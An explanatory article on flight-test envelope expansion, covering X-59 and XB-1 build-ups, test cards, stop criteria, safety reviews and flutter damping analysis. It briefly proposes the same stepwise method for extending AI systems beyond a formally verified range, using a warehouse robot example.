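# Flight-test envelope expansion, and its use as a method for extending the operating range of AI systems

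## What is a flight envelope, and what does it mean to expand it?

A flight envelope is the set of conditions in which a crew may fly an aircraft, including its speed, altitude, wing load, weight and centre of gravity. Envelope expansion is the stage of flight testing in which a team enlarges this set, starting from a small trusted region and working outwards towards the aircraft's design limits. The same practice may serve as a template for artificial intelligence (AI) when someone has proved a system safe in one set of conditions and its owner wants to use it in another.

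### The shape of the envelope

On a graph with speed along the bottom and altitude up the side, the region in which an ordinary aircraft can hold level flight looks roughly like an upside-down U. The left edge is the stall speed, below which the wing cannot carry the aircraft's weight. This edge slopes to the right because air thins with altitude, so the aircraft has to fly faster to get the same lift. The top edge is the altitude at which the engine has no power to spare for a climb. A Cessna 150, a small two-seat trainer, needs about 60 horsepower to hold 90 mph at 2,500 feet and normally has a 100-horsepower engine, which leaves about 40 for climbing, turning or speeding up. This surplus shrinks with altitude until it reaches zero at the top edge. The right edge is the top speed, which is limited by drag in some aircraft and by structural strength or flutter in others. Flutter is a self-reinforcing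 vibration in which the airflow puts energy into a flexible structure.

Two dimensions are not enough, though. The load factor, written *n*, is the lift on the wings divided by the aircraft's weight. It is 1 in level flight and 2 in a turn that makes everyone on board feel twice as heavy. The stall speed depends on it:

V = √(2nW / ρSC)

Here W is the weight, ρ the density of the air, S the area of the wing and C the highest lift coefficient the wing can reach (a measure of how much lift it gets from a given flow of air). Stall speed grows with the square root of *n*, so an aircraft that stalls at 50 mph in level flight stalls at about 71 mph in that turn. At 60 mph, the aircraft is inside the envelope when flying straight but outside it in the turn. An aircraft can also exceed the speed limits of its envelope. In a dive, gravity adds to the engine's thrust and can carry the aircraft past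 any speed it could reach in level flight, so crews need written limits as well as physical ones.

### Design, demonstrated and operational envelopes

People in aviation use "envelope" for three regions, which differ in the authority behind each. The X-59 is a good example of all three. It is an experimental jet that NASA and its contractor Lockheed Martin developed to fly faster than sound with a quiet thump instead of the usual boom.

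The design envelope is the region that engineers have calculated to be safe. For the X-59, it had to include the mission conditions of Mach 1.4 (1.4 times the speed of sound, about 925 mph) at 55,000 feet. The demonstrated envelope is the region in which somebody has flown the aircraft and examined the data. The X-59 had no demonstrated envelope until its first flight on 28 October 2025. That flight established a small one, which reached about 230 mph and 12,000 feet according to Liberal.gr's *NASA* (2026), a Greek news report on the tests.

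The X-59 then went through envelope expansion in the ordinary sense. *NASA's X-59 Prepares for Second Flight* (NASA, 2026) set out a plan to return to about 230 mph at 12,000 feet, run functional checks there, and only then go on to 260 mph at 20,000 feet. By 7 April 2026 the aircraft had flown as high as 32,000 feet, and on 10 and 14 April it reached 43,000 feet and speeds of up to Mach 0.95, as Liberal.gr reported. On 5 June it passed the speed of sound, flying at Mach 1.1 and 43,400 feet (NASA, 2026, *NASA's X-59 Aircraft Flies Supersonic for First Time*). A week later it flew at its mission condition, Mach 1.4 at 55,000 feet, according to Aviation Week's *NASA X-59 Flies At Mach 1.4 ‘Mission Conditions’* (2026). The demonstrated envelope had then reached the part of the design envelope that mattered most to the project.

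The operational envelope is the region in which ordinary crews may fly, and the regulator, the armed service or the operator sets its limits. The X-59 had no operational envelope in June. It is meant to fly over American communities so that NASA can ask people how the thump sounds to them, and NASA planned those flights for after the expansion phase and a further phase of acoustic tests.

The operational envelope of a finished aircraft normally lies inside the demonstrated one. Manufacturers show that an aircraft is safe beyond the limits in its flight manual, so a crew that slightly exceeds a limit is still flying in conditions that a test pilot has flown. The distance between the two envelopes is a margin, which is the gap between the present condition and the limit, in a stated unit such as knots or a percentage of load. Amateur builders follow the same rule. Kitplanes' *The Envelope,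 Please*, an article for people who build aircraft from kits, says most owners don't need to fly to the very edges of the envelope, but advises them to test at least beyond where they plan to go with passengers.

A flight can demonstrate less than it seems to. EAA's *Hands, Mind, and Heart*, also written for home builders, points out that a first flight probably took place with half the fuel and very little payload. The owner has learned that the aircraft flies and is reasonably controllable, but not how it behaves at full weight or whether full tanks move the centre of gravity outside its limits. A demonstrated envelope also applies only to the aircraft as it was when tested. After the X-59's first flight, the team removed the engine, part of the tail, the seat and more than 70 panels for inspection, then reinstalled them, so the second flight was to begin at a condition from the first.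 Kitplanes notes that kit builders who stuck to the plans can use evidence from the factory and other owners about the edges of the envelope. Most of that evidence no longer applies if the builder changed the wing, even if the aircraft has the same name.

### Why calculation and wind tunnels do not suffice

Engineers can calculate a design envelope, but test teams still spend months flying out to its limits because each tool used in the calculation leaves something out.

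A wind-tunnel model is usually much smaller than the aircraft, which can affect how air flows close to its surface. This flow depends on the Reynolds number, ρVL/μ, where ρ is the density of the air, V its speed, L the length of the object and μ the viscosity of the air. A one-tenth scale model in the same air at the same speed has one-tenth of the Reynolds number, so the thin layer of air next to its skin may separate from the wing at a different place than on the real aircraft. Engineers can partly correct for this by pressurising or cooling the tunnel. The tunnel walls also disturb the flow. A stiff metal model does not bend as a real wing does, and a flexible one is hard to scale correctly in shape, mass and stiffness at once.

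Computer models also have weaknesses, and these are worst where the physics changes, as it does near the speed of sound. Shock waves form there on some parts of an aircraft while the air over other parts is still subsonic, and a small error in the predicted position of a shock can considerably change the predicted forces on a control surface. The finished aircraft also differs slightly from the drawings. Much of what can go wrong is not aerodynamic. *NASA's X-59 Prepares for First Supersonic Flight* (NASA, 2026) lists fuel, hydraulics, environmental controls and the camera system that replaces the forward windshield among the things that the first block of flights helped the team assess.

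The calculations are more reliable in some flight conditions than in others, and testers begin where they trust them most. For a new aircraft, that usually means a moderate speed, a moderate altitude and gentle manoeuvres. The airflow there is well understood, the loads are far below the limits, many earlier aircraft have flown in similar conditions, and the pilot has height and time to recover. Testers avoid starting at the slowest possible speed because the aircraft would be close to stalling. Expansion therefore goes in more than one direction. NASA reports that after a period of higher and faster flights, the X-59 team turned to lower and slower ones to see how the aircraft behaved across a range of conditions.

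An aircraft's first flight has to be a large step because the aircraft is either airborne or not, but everything after it can be gradual. NASA called the first flight the X-59's biggest leap so far for this reason.

### The four parts of the method

Envelope expansion has four working parts: small steps, instruments, stop criteria that the team sets beforehand, and model correlation.

If the model was about right at the last condition, taking a small step limits how wrong it can be at the next one. Jim Less, the X-59 test pilot, described adding speed and altitude "in small, measured chunks". Testers call this a build-up approach. A test point is a specified condition and manoeuvre at which they take data.

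The size of a step depends on which variable is measured. Many of the forces on an airframe scale with dynamic pressure, ½ρV², where ρ is the air's density and V is its speed relative to the aircraft. In a standard atmosphere, and if NASA's speeds are true airspeeds, dynamic pressure is about 4.5 kilopascals at 230 mph and 12,000 feet, and about 4.4 at 260 mph and 20,000 feet. The planned second flight was therefore to be higher and faster with almost no change in dynamic pressure. The move from Mach 1.1 at 43,400 feet to Mach 1.4 at 55,000 feet looks large on a graph of speed and altitude, but dynamic pressure falls slightly, from about 13.5 kilopascals to 12.5. The Mach number changed most. A team that considered only speed and altitude would misjudge both steps. The variable to watch is the one for which the model's predictions are least certain.

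Instruments let engineers learn more from a flight than whether the aircraft came back. The X-59 has strain gauges, which measure tiny stretching in the structure to show the forces on it. Engineers monitor the aircraft's performance while the pilot runs through the test points, and a chase aircraft flies nearby to observe.

A stop criterion is a condition, fixed before the test, that ends the manoeuvre, the flight or the whole expansion. It might be a limit on load, vibration or temperature. Fixing the limit in advance matters more than its exact value, because a crew in the middle of an expensive flight that seems to be going well is badly placed to decide how much vibration is too much.

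Model correlation means comparing the measured behaviour with the model's prediction for that test point before going on to the next. Suppose, with invented figures, that a team has agreed to stop if the bending load at the wing root reaches 80 per cent of the structure's limit. At today's test point the model predicted 50 per cent and the gauges measured 55. The model predicts 70 for the next point, which is ten percentage points below the stop criterion. If the measured load is again a tenth higher than predicted, it will be 77, and if the error is growing, it may reach 80. The wing was never in danger today, so a team that looked only at today's load would have carried on. The comparison with the prediction gives the team a reason to take a smaller step, or to stay on the ground until it knows why the model was wrong.

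### AI systems with a verified range

Some AI systems could come with a safety argument much stricter than a design calculation. In formal verification, engineers prove mathematically that a system cannot do certain things. The proof needs a world model (a mathematical description of the system's surroundings) and a safety specification (a statement of what must not happen). A verifier, usually a computer program, proves that the system meets the specification within the world model.

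A simple example is a warehouse robot driven by a neural network. The specification is that the robot must never run into a person. The world model assumes that people walk at no more than 2 metres per second, the robot drives at no more than 1.5 metres per second, and its sensor detects anyone within 2.5 metres. It also assumes that the brakes act after a delay of 0.2 seconds and then slow the robot on the warehouse floor by at least 3 metres per second every second. The verifier has to show that the network commands full braking whenever the sensor detects a person. The rest of the proof is arithmetic. The robot rolls 0.3 metres during the delay and just under 0.4 metres while braking. The whole stop takes 0.7 seconds, in which a person walking towards the robot covers up to 1.4 metres. The robot and the person therefore cover at most about 2.1 metres between them before the robot stops,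 which is less than the sensor's 2.5-metre range.

Such a proof shows that nothing forbidden happens up to time T, for any starting state in one set and any disturbance in another. The verified range consists of the conditions, assumptions and length of time for which the proof holds. Like a design envelope, it comes from a model. A correct proof rules out mistakes in the reasoning from the model to the conclusion, but the model itself may still be wrong.

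Suppose the warehouse is short of staff and a supervisor starts sending the robot through the loading bay, where the floor is often wet. The brakes there slow it by only 1.5 metres per second every second, so it takes 1.2 seconds to stop, and robot and pedestrian together need almost 3.5 metres. The proof no longer applies, although the software and the certificate have not changed. This is silent extension, the use of a system beyond the range its safety evidence covers, without a decision or a record. The supervisor probably never thought of the proof, and a month without an accident would make the new route feel normal.

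Conventional automation has some protection against this, because a person is supposed to notice. *Autonomous Advanced Aerial Mobility* (Mishra and Palanisamy, 2023) describes an airliner's autopilot as working under constant human supervision, with a pilot who has to take over when the aircraft leaves its usual operating envelope. It defines a fully autonomous vehicle as one that copes with a changing environment without human assistance. Such a vehicle has no pilot to notice that conditions have changed, so unless someone else is watching for this, nobody may notice.

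Envelope expansion may be the opposite of silent extension, because the team has to name the new condition before anyone enters it, write down what the model predicts there and what would end the test, and look at the data before going further. In the warehouse, someone would decide to open the loading bay to the robot, measure its braking on the wet floor at very low speed with no people nearby, and otherwise keep it out until the proof held for the measured braking figures.

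## How is a build-up planned and flown?

Most of the work in an envelope expansion happens on the ground. A fifteen-second manoeuvre may follow months of calculation and argument, and the crew usually can't go on to a harder one until engineers have looked at the data.

### Ground tests and test points

A team needs a structural model good enough to make predictions worth checking, so it tests the real aircraft before flying it. *Structures Flight Test Handbook* (Norton, 1990), a training text for new engineers at the US Air Force Flight Test Center, puts wind-tunnel tests and a ground vibration test before flutter flights. In the vibration test, engineers support the aircraft softly enough that it can move almost as freely as in the air. They shake it and record the frequencies at which it responds most strongly and the shape it bends into at each one. Then they adjust the computer model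 until it reproduces both. If the aircraft later behaves unexpectedly in flight, the cause is more likely to be aerodynamic than a mistake about the structure's mass or stiffness.

Strain gauges also need to be calibrated on the ground. Each gauge measures strain at only one spot, but the limit in a test plan is usually a load on the whole wing. Engineers therefore apply known forces to the wing and record each gauge's reading so they can convert later readings into loads.

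Other instruments need to be checked in flight. An aircraft calculates its speed and altitude from air pressure, which its own body disturbs, and an error in these readings would shift every test point. NASA reported that the X-59 made passes 500 feet above the runway, with its landing gear up and down, to help the team assess the system that takes these readings.

A team chooses test points by working back from the edge it wants to reach. If operators will need to turn at 4 g at 300 knots, the plan might have points at 2, 3, 3.5 and 4 g, closer together towards the end because the structure has less strength in reserve there. Changing one thing at a time helps because an odd result then has only one likely cause. The team also has to work out which points depend on others. For example, it should check the pilot's oxygen supply before planning a flight to an altitude where the pilot needs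 it.

Smaller steps are not automatically safer. A plan with fifty very small steps could expose a pilot to more danger than one with fifteen well-chosen steps, because each extra flight brings another take-off and landing. In Boom Supersonic's *Expect the Unexpected During Flight Test*, Erin Young, who helped lead the flight tests of the company's small supersonic demonstrator, XB-1, says her team kept the number of flights and the flying time down and tried to get as much data as possible from each flight.

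### Hazard analysis and safety review

The plan then goes to reviewers who did not write it. The Flight Test Safety Committee's *The Air Force Flight Test Center Test Safety Review Process* describes how this worked at the centre where Norton's engineers trained. The project team wrote a separate analysis for each hazard specific to the test, leaving out the general dangers of flying.

For a hard turn, the hazard might be too much load on the wing. The cause could be a pilot who pulls too hard or a model that underestimates the load, and the effect would be a damaged or lost aircraft. The team listed "minimizing procedures" to prevent the overload, such as smaller steps or practice in a simulator, and "corrective actions" for the crew to take if it happened anyway, such as easing the pull, slowing down and asking the chase pilot to look at the wing. The team also rated the hazard's severity,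 from negligible to catastrophic, and its probability, from improbable to frequent.

At least one member of the centre's test safety office reviewed each plan, and an operations representative and an engineer generally did too. Reviewers had to know the type of test but could not belong to the test team. For tests that looked medium or high risk, the reviewers, the project manager and the pilot generally held a formal meeting to go through the documents page by page, which could take several days. The board discussed the build-up and could recommend changes to it. It then rated the risk that would remain with every precaution taken as low, medium or high, either for the whole test or for individual points.

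This rating determined who had to approve the test. An operations group commander could accept low risk and a wing commander medium risk, but high risk needed approval from the general in charge of the centre. The board only advised. Teams have a practical reason to make their plans safer, since riskier plans need a more senior signature, and it is clear who made the decision. The weakness is that the rating depends on what experienced people can imagine going wrong in a test that nobody has flown.

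Companies hold similar reviews. Flight Test & Safety Consultants' *Flight Readiness Review* (2012) is a template for the review before a first flight. A senior engineering executive normally chairs the review, and its members include the test pilot, the maintenance manager and quality assurance staff. They mark ten areas green, yellow or red, including the instrumentation and the envelope expansion plan. Red means the work will not be ready in time, which can postpone the flight or reduce what the crew attempts. Testing may begin once the chairperson signs the test plan. The template also calls for quarantining the aircraft after its release for flight, presumably so that nobody alters it after the inspection.

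### Flying one test point

Before take-off, the crew and engineers review the test cards, short sheets that set out each test point, in a briefing. Boom's team also rehearsed every XB-1 flight in a simulator. One member secretly chose problems for the others to handle, such as unexpected weather, a dead engine or a loss of hydraulic power.

During the flight, a radio link called telemetry sends the measurements to a control room, where each engineer watches a few of them. The pilot is busy flying and can't see most of this data. One person, usually called the test conductor, speaks to the pilot on behalf of the engineers.

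*Test Point Flow*, a guide to running tests, divides a test point into setup, procedure and recovery. It says that crews often make calls late or leave them out, and handle the change from one point to the next badly. Its hypothesis is that much depends on whether everyone understands where each phase begins and ends, so it sets out a fixed order of radio calls. The crew reports that it is ready, and control clears it to fly to the test condition, such as a certain speed, altitude and flap setting. When the crew reports that it has arrived, control clears it to start the manoeuvre. The crew then carries out the recovery, bringing the aircraft safely back to normal flight, and control closes the point and names the next one.

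The manoeuvres can be modest. The Aviationist's *NASA’s X-59 QueSST Goes Supersonic* (2026) describes one called a wings-level push, in which the pilot lowers the nose in a controlled way so that engineers can see how the aircraft responds in pitch and whether it is stable. In another, the pilot extends the landing gear at a set speed while engineers measure the changes in drag, pitch and vibration.

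NASA (2026) says the X-59 team reviews some of the data while the aircraft is still in the air, comparing it with predictions from a simulation called a "real-time digital twin". Pilots, engineers and maintenance staff then review the results between flights. After 25 flights, NASA said the aircraft's controllability, stability margin and loads matched the simulations closely, though it gave no figures for the differences. The team had still made minor adjustments to the control software along the way.

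A test point needs several approvals before it is flown, but one person can stop it. A commander or executive accepts the risk of the plan, the readiness review releases the aircraft, and the control room clears the crew to start. *Test Point Flow* sets out calls in which only the control room gives clearances, but either the control room or the crew may announce that the manoeuvre is over and the recovery has begun. On most test teams, anyone in the aircraft, the control room or the chase plane may call a stop, and the pilot may refuse a point that everyone else has cleared. The person who calls the stop doesn't have to show that there was any danger, since an unnecessary stop usually wastes only some fuel and time, while a late one can result in the loss of the aircraft.

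### Stop criteria on a worked test card

Suppose, with invented figures, that a small jet has flown a 3 g turn at 300 knots and the loads on its wings agreed with the model. The team wants to reach 4 g, and the card for the next point looks like this:

| Part of the card | Entry |
|---|---|
| Setup | 15,000 feet, give or take 500; 300 knots, give or take 5; gear and flaps up; control room receiving good data from both wing roots |
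| Procedure | Roll into a left turn, tighten it to 3.5 g over ten seconds, hold for three seconds |
| Recovery | Ease the pull, level the wings, return to 15,000 feet |
| Prediction | Bending load of 62 per cent of the structural limit at each wing root |
| End the manoeuvre if | Either root reaches 80 per cent; speed leaves the range of 290 to 310 knots; data from either root drop out; anyone notices something they can't explain |
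| Do not go on to 4 g if | Either root differs from the prediction by more than 5 percentage points; anything that ended the manoeuvre remains unexplained |

The 80 per cent figure is a measured limit, which is the easiest kind of stop criterion to apply because it needs no interpretation. The remaining 20 per cent gives the pilot time to react.

The 5-point rule covers departures from prediction in either direction, since a load well below the prediction also means that something in the team's understanding is wrong.

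Lost or doubtful data are a reason to stop even when the aircraft is flying well. If the signal from the left wing disappears halfway through the turn, the engineers can no longer tell whether the load is near 80 per cent, and the pilot can't judge it accurately by feel.

A condition out of tolerance, such as a speed of 285 knots, is usually the least serious problem. The model's prediction was for a different condition, so the crew sets up again and repeats the turn. Several misses in a row might mean the point is harder to fly than the planners thought.

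The last criterion covers unexplained events, and the X-59's second flight had one. On 20 March 2026 the pilot, Jim Less, saw a system warning several minutes into the flight. The aircraft returned and landed nine minutes after take-off, as NASA (2026) reported. The flight was planned to last an hour, according to AIN's *NASA Second X-59 Flight Cut Short from Warning Light* (2026). Investigators later found that the warning was false because the indicator's instrumentation had been installed incorrectly. The team fixed the instrumentation, and the X-59 flew again on 26 and 27 March, according to Aviation Week's *NASA’s X-59 Returns To Flight After False Positive Cockpit Warning* (2026).

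The X-59 team lost most of a flight and six days to the false alarm. False alarms also do harm if they are so frequent that crews stop believing them, and the team later fixed a fault that made the aircraft's systems treat nuisance alerts as cautions. But Less could not tell in the air that this warning was false, so it made sense to find out on the ground.

Ending a manoeuvre and halting the expansion are separate decisions. A pilot ends a manoeuvre in a second or two, to get the aircraft out of a condition that may be dangerous or useless. Ending a turn early because the speed was wrong, for example, need not delay the programme. The team halts the expansion when it no longer understands the aircraft well enough to predict the next point. This can happen even after a turn that goes perfectly, and the halt may last for weeks.

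On the invented card, the crew flies the turn within 3 knots of the right speed and the pilot reports nothing unusual. The right wing root reads 62 per cent, as predicted, but the left one reads 54. Even though the left reading is low rather than high, the 8-point difference means that the crew can't go on to 4 g under the card's rules, and the load tests end for the day.

Back in the hangar, engineers press on the left wing with a known force and find that the gauge reads 13 per cent too low because its glue has partly failed. If the crew had gone on to harder turns, the real load would have been about 92 per cent when this gauge showed 80. The team replaces and calibrates the gauge, then puts 3 g and 3.5 g back on the list ahead of 4 g. If the gauge had been accurate, the error would have been in the model of the wing, and the team would have needed new predictions before flying any more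 load points.

### When "low to high" is the wrong order

Testers usually order test points from low to high, with gentle turns before hard ones, small control movements before large ones, and low speeds before high ones. Jespersen (2021), in *Deconstructing Myths about the Build-up Approach*, objects that this order can put the more dangerous point first. He was an instructor at a test pilot school and takes his examples from two military trainers, the propeller-driven T-6B and the supersonic T-38C.

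The T-6B has a lot of spare power at low altitude. In a low-g turn at full power, the pilot may have to raise the nose steeply to stop the aircraft from speeding up, and the aircraft can soon end up out of tolerance or in an unusual attitude. A turn at higher g may stay level. The T-6B also rolls slowly at low and medium speeds. If the pilot starts a full roll with a small movement of the stick, the nose drops a long way while the aircraft is upside down, and the roll ends in a steep dive. A larger movement completes the roll faster and leaves the aircraft in a more predictable position.

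The T-38C has the opposite problem at high altitude: very little spare power. To make a hard turn at high speed there, the pilot has to bank past the normal angle and pull almost straight down through the test altitude, and may accidentally go supersonic at the end. A plan ordered from least spare power to most would put these turns first. The engine is also prone to stall or go out at high altitude and lower speeds, where even normal throttle movements after a test point can shut it down. Starting at a higher speed avoids this.

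In another of Jespersen's T-38C examples, the aircraft responds sluggishly in pitch when slow and very sharply when fast. A pilot who tests the slow points first may get used to large, quick stick movements and then overstress the aircraft by using them at high speed. Jespersen thinks it may be less risky to start with the fast points and make the movements larger as the aircraft slows.

He proposes that planners also consider how complicated a point is to fly and what the aircraft will be doing when the point ends. He suggests that the team review its list as it learns and revise the order if it no longer makes sense.

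Jespersen's examples depend on aircraft whose behavior pilots already know well. With a new aircraft, nobody can be sure in advance that a small stick movement will end in a dive, so low to high is still a reasonable first guess, and he too keeps the test envelope as the main consideration. Revising the order is also risky, because a team behind schedule can find technical reasons to skip ahead. The safety board reviewed a particular build-up, so a substantially different one should probably go back to the board.

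### The order XB-1 and the X-59 flew

XB-1 kept its landing gear down throughout its first flight, in March 2024, because Boom's team wanted to test other critical systems first. The team first raised the gear on the second flight. On the third, the team flew the largest pitch and yaw angles it expected to need later and checked the pilot's oxygen system. The fourth flight reached 2.78 g and was the first to use a device that shakes the aircraft so that engineers can measure how quickly vibrations die away.

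The team only then began to focus on speed and altitude. The aircraft reached Mach 0.69 on the fifth flight, 20,000 feet on the sixth and Mach 0.82 on the seventh. The eighth reached Mach 0.8, but the pilot flew with the stability augmentation system switched off. This system makes small automatic corrections, and the team wanted to know that the pilot could manage if it failed. For the ninth flight, the team planned to finish the tests with the shaking device and go up to Mach 0.9. XB-1 first flew faster than sound in January 2025, on its twelfth flight.

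Boom is describing its own success, and its account gives milestones but no predictions or measured loads. It does show how much of the order came from dependencies between steps. The oxygen check came before the climb to 20,000 feet, and the pilot flew without the automatic corrections at a speed the aircraft had already exceeded.

The X-59's programme has been longer:

| Date | Speed and altitude | Purpose or result |
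|---|---|---|
| 28 October 2025 | 230 mph, 12,000 feet | First flight |
| 20 March 2026 | Nine minutes in the air | Early landing after a false warning |
| 7 April | 32,000 feet | Higher altitude |
| 10 and 14 April | Mach 0.8 to 0.95, 43,000 feet | Eighth and ninth flights |
| 30 April | Mach 0.8 to 0.95, 12,000 to 43,000 feet | First day with two flights |
| By late May | Lower and slower | Behaviour across a wider range of conditions |
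| 5 June | Mach 1.1, 43,400 feet | First supersonic flight |
| 12 June | Mach 1.4, 55,000 feet | Mission condition |
| 21 August | Mach 1.2, 49,000 feet | 25th flight |
| 22 to 25 September | Mach 1.53 | Six flights; highest speed |
| 21 October | Mach 1.4, 55,000 feet | Mission condition again |

The X-59 flew high and fast early in its build-up, then lower and slower while the team worked through the findings. Cathy Bahm, NASA's project manager, said that the team wanted to get "as high and fast as soon as we could" to look at the riskier part of the envelope early, NASA reported. She wanted to give the engineers time, whereas Jespersen was concerned with how a manoeuvre ends, but both would choose the order to suit the particular aircraft. The X-59 still approached the speed of sound gradually, and the team reviewed its progress in late May before the aircraft went supersonic.

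By 12 June, the X-59 had reached its mission speed and altitude, having made fewer than half of the flights it would complete by late September. NASA (2026) said at the time that months of performance testing remained. An envelope is an area, so engineers learn little from one flight to a far corner about how the aircraft behaves in a hard turn or with its landing gear down somewhere in the middle. Much of the summer's work therefore took place inside limits that the aircraft had already reached.

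According to RTTNews' *Quiet Supersonic Aircraft X-59 Hits A New Top Speed* (2026), the September flights brought the total to 38, and the aircraft then went into about three weeks of maintenance, with a systems review to follow. El Cronista's *NASA's experimental X-59 aircraft has flown faster than the speed of sound* (2026) reports the flight on 21 October and gives the highest altitude so far as just over 56,000 feet. In May, NASA was beginning a block of flights that it expected to reach Mach 1.6 and 60,000 feet.

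After the first two-flight day, NASA said it had also hoped to finish the envelope expansion and the sound measurements that follow it by the end of 2026. On 26 November, *NASA Takes Ownership of X-59 Supersonic Aircraft* (Ryan, 2026) described the aircraft as still moving towards those measurements, with Lockheed Martin continuing to support the tests.

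## How do testers decide that the next point is safe?

A team approving a test point has data only from slower or gentler points, so it has to predict something it has not measured. The team can usually predict the load on a wing, because the load rises fairly steadily as the pilot turns harder. Flutter is harder to predict, because an aircraft can fly smoothly at one speed and start to break up a few knots faster. The best warning is often a small change in how quickly the aircraft's vibrations die away.

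### How flutter begins

A flexible structure has several natural patterns of vibration, called modes, each with its own frequency. A wing, for example, has one mode in which it bends up and down and another in which it twists along its length. In still air, both vibrations die away because friction in the structure uses up their energy. The rate at which a vibration dies away is called its damping. Moving air normally adds damping, so at moderate speeds vibrations tend to die away sooner as the aircraft flies faster.

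As the aircraft speeds up, air forces change the frequencies of its modes and may bring two of them together. The modes can then combine, and Norton explains that whether this is dangerous depends on timing. If the wing reaches the top of its bend just as its leading edge is furthest down, the air adds no net energy to the movement. If the twist comes a quarter of a cycle later, the leading edge points up while the wing is rising and down while it is falling, so the lift pushes the wing in the direction it is already moving.

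In flutter, the air puts more energy into the structure than the structure can dissipate, so each swing is larger than the last. According to Norton, damage may follow within two or three cycles, which is about half a second in a mode with five cycles a second. A pilot in a hard turn can ease the pull when a gauge reaches its limit, but there may be no time to react to flutter. The team therefore has to stop at a lower speed, while the vibrations are still dying away.

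Designers move flutter to speeds above those at which the aircraft will fly, rather than eliminate it, and flight testers have to find out whether the margin is large enough. Norton describes a T-33 jet with wing-tip fuel tanks whose pilot flew some unplanned test points at higher speeds. The wings fluttered, and although he was able to drop the tanks and land, the aircraft was beyond repair.

### Von Schlippe's method and the Ju 90

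In the early years of aviation, pilots flew a new aircraft to its top speed to see whether it held together. *A Historical Overview of Flight Flutter Testing* (Kehoe, 1995), a review by a NASA engineer, dates the first formal flutter test to 1935, when von Schlippe tried a safer method in Germany. He used a rotating unbalanced weight to shake the aircraft at the frequencies to which it responded most, measured the size of the vibration, and repeated this at increasing speeds.

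The method works because the size of such a vibration is roughly inversely proportional to the damping. If the damping halves, the same shaking produces a vibration about twice as large. Von Schlippe plotted this size against airspeed and looked for the speed at which the curve turned sharply upwards. In principle, he could estimate the flutter speed without reaching it.

German testers used the method successfully on several aircraft until 1938, when a Junkers Ju 90 airliner fluttered and crashed during flight tests. Kehoe reports that the probable causes were inadequate equipment for shaking the aircraft and for measuring and recording its response. The method was sound in principle, but poor measurements can make the curve look flat when the real one is already rising. American engineers tried the method in the 1940s. In a test of a Cessna AT-8 in November 1941, they barely escaped destructive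 flutter, according to Kehoe.

### Reading damping from a dying vibration

Today's testers still shake the aircraft, measure its response and work out how stable it is. One common way is to shake it at one frequency, stop suddenly, and watch the vibration die away. The logarithmic decrement, written δ, turns this decay into a number:

δ = (1/n) ln(x₀ / xₙ)

Here x₀ is the height of one peak and xₙ is the height of the peak n cycles later. The damping ratio, ζ, is very nearly δ/2π. A structure with a ratio of 0 would swing forever, and one with a ratio of 1 would not swing.

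In an invented example, a wing-tip sensor records a peak of 2.0 g at 300 knots and a peak of 0.57 g four cycles later. The natural logarithm of 2.0/0.57 is about 1.26. Dividing that by four, for the four cycles, and then by 2π gives a damping ratio of about 0.050. With the same first peak, the peak four cycles later is 0.68 g at 340 knots and 0.94 g at 380 knots, which gives damping ratios of about 0.043 and 0.030. The aircraft is still stable, but its vibrations take longer to die out as speed increases.

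Real traces contain noise and often several modes at once. The result also depends on how the team shakes the aircraft. The cheapest way is for the pilot to rap the control stick, which mainly excites modes below about 10 cycles a second. Other teams have used small rockets, moving weights inside the wing tips, or small vanes that swing back and forth in the airflow. Some rely on turbulence, which needs no equipment but may not shake the right part of the aircraft.

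A test can miss flutter if it shakes the aircraft too weakly. Kehoe describes a test in the 1950s in which rudder movements produced no flutter in an aircraft's fin, but small rockets then triggered flutter at a speed 5 knots lower. The aircraft had already flown past its flutter speed without anyone knowing. In 1986 a Transavia PL12, a small Australian aircraft, completed flutter tests in which only control movements and turbulence shook the aircraft. On a later flight in rough weather, its rudder and tail boom shook violently.

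Weak shaking also scatters the damping estimates and tends to make them too low, as Kehoe notes from tests of the B-58 bomber and the F-16XL fighter. Low estimates err on the side of safety, but a mode that never shows up in the data gets no estimate at all, and the chart looks normal without it.

### Extending the trend

The most common way to judge the next point is to plot damping against airspeed and extend the trend until it reaches zero. The three invented measurements above give very different answers depending on the curve:

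| Curve | Estimated flutter speed | Speed limit with a 15 per cent margin | Predicted damping ratio at 420 knots |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best straight line through all three points | 504 knots | 438 knots | 0.021 |
| Straight line through the last two | 472 knots | 411 knots | 0.017 |
| Quadratic through all three | 439 knots | 382 knots | 0.011 |

The US military standard that Norton cites requires an aircraft to be free of flutter up to 15 per cent beyond its design limit speed. It also requires a damping value, G, of at least 0.03. G is twice the damping ratio, so the ratio must be at least 0.015. The Federal Aviation Administration's rule for large civil aircraft, section 25.629, also uses 15 per cent. It requires a proper margin of damping and no large, rapid loss of damping near the maximum speed flown in the tests, but it sets no single damping figure.

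Flight tests normally stop at about the design limit, so calculation has to cover most of the last 15 per cent. The military figures have exceptions too. According to Norton, testers accepted G values as low as 0.01 on some F-16s carrying weapons, and the U-2R spy plane lacked the full speed margin in parts of its envelope.

In the invented example, a team that trusted the best straight line would set the speed limit at 438 knots, one knot below the speed at which the quadratic predicts flutter. If the quadratic is right, the aircraft has in effect already reached its limit at 380 knots.

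The three measurements don't show which curve is right. The quadratic allows for damping that falls at an increasing rate, which seems to be happening here, but it is very sensitive to measurement error. If the damping ratio at 380 knots were 0.033 instead of 0.030, the quadratic's estimate would rise from 439 to 469 knots. On the trace, that change in damping would lower the fourth peak from 0.94 g to 0.87 g.

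A sensible team would probably test at 400 knots before trying 420, where the quadratic predicts damping below the military minimum. All three curves predict damping of at least 0.021 at 400 knots, so a measurement there would be safe if any of them is about right. It might also show whether damping is falling faster than the straight lines predict. Norton likewise recommends smaller steps near the predicted flutter speed or wherever damping is falling quickly.

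### The flutter margin and the flutterometer

Damping can stay level until late, so engineers have looked for quantities that change earlier. In 1964 Zimmerman and Weissenburger proposed one that uses the frequencies of the two combining modes as well as their damping. Lind (2003), in *Flight-Test Evaluation of Flutter Prediction Methods*, gives the full formula. When damping is light and the frequencies are well apart, it reduces to roughly this:

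F = β₁β₂(ω₂² − ω₁²)² / (β₁ + β₂)²

Here β₁ and β₂ are the rates at which the two modes decay, and ω₁ and ω₂ are their frequencies. The margin F reaches zero when either decay rate does. It also shrinks as the frequencies get closer. If two modes start at 3 and 5 cycles a second and move to 3.4 and 4.6, this simplified margin drops to 36 per cent of its starting value, even if the decay rates stay the same.

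In theory, F follows a quadratic curve when plotted against dynamic pressure, which gives testers a reason to extend that curve to zero. If they track only damping, they have to guess the curve's shape. But the theory assumes that exactly two modes are involved, and calculating F requires good damping values for both.

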